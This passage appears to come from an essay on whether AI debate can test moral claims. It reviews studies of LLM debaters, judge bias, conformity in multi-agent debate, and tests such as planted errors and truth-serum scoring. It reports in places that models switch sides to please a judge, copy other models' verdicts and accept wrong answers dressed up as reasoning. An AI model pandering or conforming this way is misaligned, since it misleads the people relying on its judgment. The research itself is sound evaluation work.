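The model involves no real people, so it can't show whether moral debate works. But it suggests another reason both sides of a dispute might survive. If Ruth and Carl stop arguing, Ben may think they have run out of objections, when in fact each was worried about losing the next exchange.

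### Models arguing for and against their own views

Because an LLM has no reputation to protect and will defend whichever side it is told to, researchers can compare how well it argues for a view it favours and for one it doesn't. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) did this with o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*.

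The researchers first asked each model 300 questions, most of them moral dilemmas, five times each, and took its most common answer as its prior belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model's answer changed, which left 145. Because they kept only questions on which all four models were consistent, the results may make moral verdicts look steadier than they would be on harder questions.

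Before some of the debates, a model could choose which side to defend. When the researchers described a judge who would probably disagree with the model, such as a vindictive person for a model that put duty above revenge, the model often switched to the side the judge would like. Models rarely switched when they had no description of the judge. So if an LLM volunteers to defend farming before a panel of ranchers, it may have chosen that side to suit the panel.

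The actual judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model instructed to be objective. In one format, both debaters wrote their arguments at the same time, and every model defended both sides of each question. All four models were more persuasive when they defended the side they already favoured, including in consultancy.

In the other format, the debaters took turns, and the second speaker could answer the first and have the last word. The judge favoured the second speaker in every pairing except o3 against Gemini. This order effect should make Ben cautious about a single debate.

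The researchers then asked GPT-5 to compare arguments that the same model had written for and against its own belief, without telling it which was which. GPT-5 rated the arguments against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to contain more evidence and examples.

Strangely, the better arguments lost more often. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes effort and can produce a more elaborate case, though they doubt whether this applies to AI systems. Another possible explanation is that LLMs learn from similar text, so the judge may often favour the same view as the debater. That view could then win more often even with worse arguments.

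The judge's consistency gives this explanation some support. Although the debaters changed across repeated trials of the same question, the judge chose the same side 77.7% of the time in consultancy, 85.9% when the debaters took turns and 84.5% when they wrote at the same time. One side usually comes out ahead by chance, but a judge who tossed a coin would give its more common verdict only about 64% of the time over the eight trials in consultancy and about 58% over the 24 in simultaneous debates.

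Carro and colleagues think the judge's prior beliefs probably played a substantial role. But a judge would also be consistent if one side had the better case and kept winning on its merits. To tell these two explanations apart, we would need to know what the judge thought before the debate, which the researchers suggest measuring in future.

### Why a debater's belief isn't evidence

Carro and colleagues take their results as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They count a debater as lying if it argues against its own belief, whether or not that belief is true. By this definition, a model that sincerely defends a falsehood isn't lying, and it will have the advantage over an opponent that insincerely defends the truth.

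A model's sincere view could be evidence if its views were usually right. Suppose that whichever side a model favours wins 60% of its debates. If the model is right about moral questions 70% of the time, the correct side will win 54% of the debates, because the model favours that side in 70% of them and opposes it in the other 30%. If the farming claim wins, Ben's confidence in it should therefore rise from 50% to 54%. He would learn more by asking the model for its view, which would give him 70% confidence. If the model is right only half the time, neither its view nor the result of the debate should change his confidence.

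Being consistent doesn't make a model's view more likely to be right. A model trained mostly on the writings of cattle ranchers could give the same answer about farming however the question was worded. Sincerity doesn't make a person's belief more likely to be right either, although a farmhand who believes that pigs suffer in crates has observed the pigs directly.

### A thousand everyday disputes

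Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had models debate without a judge and try to agree with each other. Their questions came from a Reddit community where people describe a conflict in their lives and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked 1,000 posts on which commenters disagreed most. Models could blame the writer, the other person, both or neither, or ask for more information. The researchers told the models to make finding the correct verdict their top priority and not to change a verdict just to reach agreement.

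In the first version, two models answered without seeing each other's verdicts. If they disagreed, they read each other's explanations and answered again, for up to four rounds.

| Pair | Agreed in the first round | How often each changed its first verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.0% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
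| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.6% | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

GPT-4.1 and Gemini initially disagreed on 464 of the 1,000 disputes. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on six of them and Gemini on 412. The models eventually agreed on 290, nearly always because Gemini adopted GPT-4.1's verdict.

Surviving such a debate is almost no evidence that a GPT-4.1 verdict is correct. Suppose half its verdicts in those 464 disputes were correct. Even if all six that it changed were incorrect, more than 97% of its incorrect verdicts survived. The likelihood ratio is then at most about 1.03, so survival should raise Ben's confidence in a verdict from 50% to no more than 51%.

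Frequent changes of verdict don't show that a model is responding to arguments. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, changed its verdict more often than any other model tested, but it also failed to reach agreement more often.

In the second version, the models answered in turn, and each was shown the verdicts given before its own. GPT-4.1, which had rarely changed its verdict in the first version, now tended to copy earlier ones. When Claude answered first and GPT-4.1 second, they agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time. When GPT-4.1 answered first, they agreed only about 40% of the time, less often than when they answered separately.

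Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated how strongly each model stuck to its own verdicts and followed those of others. GPT-4.1's odds of giving a verdict rose 8.3-fold if it had given the same verdict in the previous round, and 9.2-fold if it had seen another model give that verdict earlier in the same round. So if GPT-4.1 had a 20% chance of blaming the writer, seeing one other model do so would raise that to about 70%, while Claude's chance would stay almost unchanged. GPT-4.1's resistance to changing its verdict therefore seems to have depended on whether it had already given one, not on how good the opposing argument was.

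Speaking order also affected what groups of three decided. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, the group cleared the writer of blame in over 70% of disputes. That effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

When models came to agree on a verdict, they also came to cite more of the same values, such as honesty or empathy. The overlap grew by 30 to 60% in debates that ended in agreement, and by only 6 to 17% in those that didn't. The models may have persuaded each other about what mattered, or one may have copied the other's verdict and repeated the reasons given for it.

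When the researchers told the models to value agreement as much as correctness, all of them changed their verdicts more often but didn't reach agreement more often. When the goal was to convince the opponent, they changed their verdicts less often and agreed less often. GPT-4.1 remained the least flexible when the researchers asked for a balance.

### Copies of one model

Copies of a single model can offer each other far fewer new considerations than models that disagree, but discussion can still change their verdicts. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) used six LLMs to repeat the human experiments on harming one person to help several. Each model rated how acceptable the action was from 1 to 7, first alone and then in a discussion with one or two copies of itself.

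In dilemmas involving direct harm, such as pushing a person to their death, all six models accepted the harm more readily in groups, though GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Across all the models, being in a group multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8. Ratings did not change significantly in dilemmas where the harm was less direct, such as flipping a switch.

The reasons for the shift seemed to differ between models. GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a moral rule when the benefits were large. Groups of Llama 3.3 copies became more favourable to some choices with better consequences, but also to some with the worst consequences. The latter change isn't an improvement even by utilitarian standards.

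So a company that seeks a second opinion on a moral question by having three copies of its model discuss it might end up with a different moral standard instead of a more careful verdict. The new standard might sometimes be better, but agreement among the copies isn't evidence that it is.

All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Sachdeva and van Nuenen, who revised their paper in 2026, say that newer models that reason before they answer have already made their main models outdated. But reasoning may not remove these effects, since two of the six models that became more accepting of harm in groups were reasoning models. The exact figures, such as GPT-4.1's revision rate of 0.6%, are unlikely to apply to other models, because they varied widely even between models of the same age.

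### Steady verdicts and correct ones

If a panel of models changes its verdict on a moral question, we can sometimes tell that it made a mistake without knowing the right answer. Suppose the panel answers a hundred yes-or-no moral questions, then answers them again with the speakers in a different order, and 20 of its verdicts change. If each question has a correct answer, one of the two verdicts on each of those 20 questions must be wrong, though nobody can say which, so at least 20 of the panel's 200 verdicts are wrong.

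The 80 verdicts that stayed the same could all be right or all be wrong. If the panel also keeps them when the debaters swap sides and when someone rewords the questions, Ben can rule out a few more ways they might be accidental. He still has no estimate of how many are correct, because a prejudice that all the speakers share would survive all these changes.

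## Testing a debate procedure when no answers are known

One way to test a debate procedure is to check whether a panel of models keeps its verdicts when the speakers swap places. An organiser can also plant a mistake in a debate and see whether anybody finds it, compare debating with simply thinking the question over again, or replay an old dispute to see which way the procedure would have moved people. None of these tests requires an answer key, though replaying an old dispute needs something close to one.

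### Changing what shouldn't matter

Software engineers can test a program without knowing its correct output by changing the input in a way that should have a predictable effect, a method called metamorphic testing. For example, if a street map has no one-way streets, the shortest route from A to B should be as long as the shortest route from B to A. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) extends this method to AI systems that make decisions where the truth is "explicitly beyond human knowledge".

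An organiser can test a debate on the farming claim in this way by repeating it with one thing changed. The organiser can swap Alice and Bob's speaking order or their sides, reword the claim, or replace the judge. *When Order Matters* (2026) compares mirrored speaking orders while keeping the models, questions and rules the same. Later speakers respond to earlier ones, so reversing the order also changes what the speakers say.

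*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when LLMs judged legal cases, reversing the order of the parties changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. Some models consistently favoured the party in one position, while others gave unstable verdicts. An organiser can tell these apart by also repeating some debates unchanged. If 18 verdicts in 100 change in the unchanged repeats and 20 change when the order is reversed, order probably isn't the main problem.

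Rewording is harder to do fairly. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three LLMs, which failed 18% of them on average. Some of the failures were false alarms because a paraphrase had accidentally changed the meaning. "It is wrong to run an animal farm" sounds close to the farming claim, but it doesn't cover someone who keeps three hens in a garden, so a judge could accept one and reject the other without being inconsistent.

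A procedure that fails a fair stability test is unreliable, but passing may mean very little, as De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet found in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026). At Google DeepMind, they trained a small LLM to argue about moral dilemmas from classic novels. It wrote eight arguments at a time, compared them in pairs, and learned to write more like the ones it preferred. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict on 14.3% of ambiguous dilemmas before training and 6.6% after.

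Its moral judgment did not improve by the researchers' other measures. In everyday conflicts, it took the narrator's side whichever person was telling the story 44.0% of the time, about as often as before (45.3%). It accepted the user's framing of a problem more often, and its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. (The researchers trained only one size of model, and each fable had a single official moral.)

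A model that sides with whoever tells the story fails a stability test, and we can detect this without knowing who was right. So the same model became steadier under one change and stayed unsteady under another. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also made the untrained model steadier by showing it four worked examples, which cut the order changes to 2.1%. But it then accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts, compared with 5.2% without the examples. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result in a medical setting, where more self-consistent models tended to be more vulnerable to mistakes. An organiser who selects a procedure only for steadiness may therefore get one that keeps its verdict when it should change it, or one that is easily swayed by framing.

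### Planting an error

Mayo could trust her scales because they gave the correct weight for books whose weight she already knew. An organiser can check part of a moral debate in much the same way, by copying a speech with one known mistake added and counting how often the debate exposes the mistake.

*Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) gives procedures for planting errors in mathematical problems, such as adding a premise that contradicts a correct one or introducing an error into a step of the solution. In a debate about farming, Bob's speech could include the false statement that free-range hens live until they die of old age. Alice's could argue that because industrial farms make animals suffer, all animal farming is wrong, which doesn't follow. *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026) lists other invalid steps that could be used, such as circular reasoning and offering only two options when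 there are more.

The organiser should record separately whether the opponent points out the mistake, whether the judge accepts the correction, and whether the verdict changes. The verdict doesn't always need to change, since a correct view can have a bad argument among its supports. The organiser also needs to run the unaltered speeches, because a critic who attacks everything will find every planted error. (The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained came close to doing this.)

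Suppose debates flag 80% of planted factual errors and wrongly flag 10% of clean speeches. Ben thinks a new speech has a 50% chance of containing an error of this kind. If the debate flags none, he should lower that to about 18%. An organiser could measure the 80% and 10% in debates about farming, unlike the survival rates Ben has had to guess.

The detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues was close to a planted-error test, since some debaters used fallacies on purpose. But the researchers rewrote only the manipulative side's speeches and kept the opponent's speeches from the original debate, so the opponent never had a chance to answer the fallacies. A proper test would let the opponent write a new reply, because the reply is supposed to expose the error.

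Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of flawed solutions with experts' notes on the errors, suggests adding errors from AI systems that are trying to avoid detection. Someone who plants a moral error must also first decide which moral claims are false. An organiser could plant "It is fine to torture a dog for fun", and every judge would notice, but that wouldn't show how well they judge the killing of a hen. If everyone is indifferent to pigs, the organiser probably is too, and won't think of planting that indifference as an error.

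### Comparing debate with thinking again

People sometimes change their answers just because someone asks them to reconsider. To find out how much debate adds, an organiser needs a control group that reconsiders without hearing any arguments.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, ran this control with five copies of GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions. Each copy first answered alone. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each then answered again under three separate conditions, always starting from its original answer:

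| Condition | What the copy saw | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | Nothing from the other copies | 37.0% |
| Stance only | The other copies' answers | 46.9% |
| Full reasoning | Their answers and their reasoning | 50.6% |

The percentages are shares of 5,200 agent-question pairs, each of which is one copy's answer to one question. Half the answers changed in the bottom row, but 37% changed even when the copies had no information from each other, so argument can't be credited with all of the changes.

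Because the questions had known answers, Hao and colleagues could also check whether the changes were improvements. Individual copies were right 42.2% of the time on these questions after self-reflection and 45.9% after full reasoning. But across all 4,900 questions, including those with no disagreement, a majority vote was right 77.35% of the time in both conditions. Compared with self-reflection, full reasoning corrected the majority's answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107.

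The control has to match the debate closely in both model and wording. Under self-reflection, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%, so one model's results can't serve as the control for another. In a separate check on harder questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider.

Hao and colleagues also ran a placebo-like test. They gave a model a wrong answer from another model, sometimes with a bare assertion that it was correct and sometimes with generic text that didn't solve the problem. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64.8% of the time with the assertion and 78.2% with the generic text. DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopted it less often with the generic text (11.8%) than with the assertion (23.8%). The results suggest that some judges respond to text that merely looks like reasoning, but the rates don't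 apply to ordinary debates, because the researchers had picked cases where GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead and the generic text was longer than the assertion.

All these controls would work on moral questions. Suppose 40% of judges change their minds about the hen after a debate. If 38% do so after a quiet half-hour instead, the arguments probably had little effect, but if only 10% do, they probably had a large one. Without known answers, though, nobody can count how many of the changes were corrections.

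### Replaying old disputes

A historical test starts from the facts and opinions of an earlier time. The organiser runs the procedure on a question people disputed at the time, such as the slave trade in 1780, and checks whether it moves judges towards the view nearly everyone now holds.

Modern people can't forget how that dispute ended, so researchers have tried to build models without that knowledge. For *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made 18 historical LLMs, two for each century from the 13th to the 21st, by further training versions of Llama 3 on texts from that century. They summarised each model's values as 19 numbers, based on its answers to thousands of moral questions. One *ProgressGym* challenge takes a method for training AI systems through the centuries in order and gives it a higher score the more the resulting system's values resemble those of later centuries.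 Neither following each century's values nor extrapolating the trend was consistently best. *ProgressGym* didn't test debate, but researchers could score a debate procedure the same way.

Llama 3 was first trained on modern text, so its 18th-century version may still retain information about Britain's abolition of slavery. Qiu and colleagues also say that their models had limited success in reflecting historical trends. Telling an ordinary LLM to play someone from 1780 isn't a solution, because role-play doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, as Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Time Machine Experiments*.

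An alternative is to train a model from scratch on old texts. Evans calls this a vintage model in *Vintage Large Language Models*. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one trained on English texts published before 1931. Some later information got in anyway, including facts about the United Nations. The researchers also used modern Claude models to help train it for conversation, which may have influenced its values. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a smaller model with an earlier cutoff. Both cutoffs are much too late for a debate on the slave trade, and a 1780 cutoff would leave far less text to train on.

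These models may not yet be good enough debaters either. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that models trained only on historical text did best when scored on the probability they gave the right answers, but couldn't match commercial models at writing their own answers. No model they tested represented the past in a fully persuasive way. Evans adds that later generations decided which old texts to keep, and that some groups left far more writing than others. A model of 1780 would be trained on much more writing by slave traders than by slaves, so it would lack much of the evidence that Anderson thinks the debaters of the time were missing.

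The test would be circular even with a perfect model of 1780. If the procedure turns judges against the slave trade, we call that a success because we are sure the slave trade was wrong, so the test measures agreement with our own views. Qiu and colleagues say they assume nothing about the direction of moral progress, but their score treats later values as better. If people had grown crueller every century, crueller values would score higher.

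Evans's proposal for science has less of this problem. He suggests asking whether a model with a 1989 cutoff could reinvent ideas "we know to be good", such as the web. We can check that the web works without relying on the views of people in 1989 or on anyone's moral opinions today. We have no such check for our present moral views, which may be badly wrong. An essay in The Philosopher predicts that later generations will be appalled by our prisons, arms trade and call centres. If that is right, a procedure that led from 1780 to exactly our views would also have led to our mistakes.

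The circularity does little harm when a procedure fails the test. If a procedure would have supported the slave trade even when given the testimony of former slaves, hardly anyone would want to rely on it now. The circularity matters more when a procedure passes and someone then applies it to farming. The procedure may have passed simply because it favours extending moral concern to more and more beings. *The Narrowing Circle*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, disputes that moral progress follows such a trend, an idea some people use to argue for vegetarianism.

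An organiser could keep a procedure from passing just by following the trend of the time by including disputes in which the reformers of the day now look wrong. In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld a Virginia law allowing the state to sterilise people it considered unfit, and many people at the time thought such laws were progressive. A procedure that only followed the trend of the 1920s would probably have approved of the law. Such cases make the test harder to pass by luck, though the standard is still what people think today.

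### Paying for honest verdicts

The tests so far assume that judges report what they really think. But some may agree with the group to avoid an argument, or give the verdict they think the organiser wants. In 2004 the economist Drazen Prelec proposed a method, the Bayesian truth serum, for rewarding honest answers even when the correct answer is unknown.

Each judge gives an answer and also predicts how many of the others will give each answer. One part of the reward is for accurate predictions. The other part depends on whether the judge's own answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

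information score = log(actual share / average predicted share)

The average prediction is a geometric mean. Suppose 40% of judges say that killing the hen is wrong, but the average prediction for that share was 25%. The judges who gave that answer score log(0.40/0.25), or about 0.47 using natural logarithms. If the other 60% all gave an answer with an average predicted share of 75%, they score about −0.22.

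A person's own opinion is evidence about what other people think. Ruth thinks killing the hen is wrong, so she will probably expect more people to agree with her than Carl would expect. She should therefore think that a group containing people like Carl will underestimate how common her view is, so answering honestly gives her the best expected score.

This reasoning requires a large group whose members start with similar beliefs and expect each other to be honest. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes, citing Prelec, that the advantage of honesty shrinks towards zero when everybody already knows how common each answer is, or when people give the same answer for different reasons, as they do in an overlapping consensus. It also cites an example by Witkowski and Parkes in which the method fails to make honesty the best strategy for a group of three.

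Peer prediction, a related method, rewards a report for how well it predicts someone else's report. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) warns that honesty is only one of its stable outcomes, and that people may be rewarded just as much if they all give an uninformative answer. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies a version to LLMs and proves that, in its theoretical model, no other stable outcome gives a higher reward than honesty.

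But an honest verdict can be wrong. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), peer prediction assumes that each person has received a noisy signal of the thing in question. For example, reviewers of a scientific paper have read it, so a good paper should get more good reviews. Moral realists and sceptics disagree about whether Ruth's reaction to the hen is such a signal, and the scores would be the same whichever side is right. If the judges are all cattle ranchers, the truth serum can at best record their opinions accurately.

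### One test for the farming claim

An organiser could combine these methods in a single experiment. She recruits 1,200 judges, including farmers, shelter volunteers and people who have never thought much about the subject. Each privately says whether the farming claim is correct, and also answers a factual question about how long free-range hens live and a moral question about whether it is all right to kill one painlessly. She then assigns the judges at random to four groups of 300:

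| Group | What happens before the judges answer again |
|---|---|
| Rethinking | They reconsider alone for as long as a debate lasts |
| Verdicts only | They reconsider after learning how other judges voted |
| Debate | They hear a debate with no planted errors |
| Debate with an error | They hear a debate with one false fact or invalid step, planted equally often on each side |

In the two debate groups, speakers argue each side and take each place in the speaking order equally often, and half the debates use a careful rewording of the claim. Opponents write new replies to the speeches that contain planted errors. All the judges give their final answers in private and predict the other judges' answers, and the truth serum determines part of their pay. Afterwards the organiser tells the judges about the planted errors. She also runs the same format with a vintage model on forced sterilisation,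 but gives the result little weight.

Before the test starts, the researcher writes down what would count as failure, such as verdicts that depend on the speaking order or debates that expose fewer than half the planted errors. Otherwise she could choose criteria afterwards to fit the results, like the Texan in Mayo's example who shoots first and then paints a bull's-eye around the bullet holes.

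Suppose support for the farming claim rises by three percentage points after rethinking, four after learning other people's verdicts, and ten after a debate without planted errors. Suppose also that speaking order makes no difference and that the debates expose 80% of the planted false facts. The arguments then seem to account for about six of the ten points.

Ben should next look at which of the smaller questions those judges answered differently. If they mostly learned how young the hens are when they die, he has good reason to trust the change, because he knows how well these debates deal with false factual claims. If they mostly changed their minds about killing a hen painlessly, he knows the arguments persuaded them, but he still has to decide for himself whether the arguments were right.
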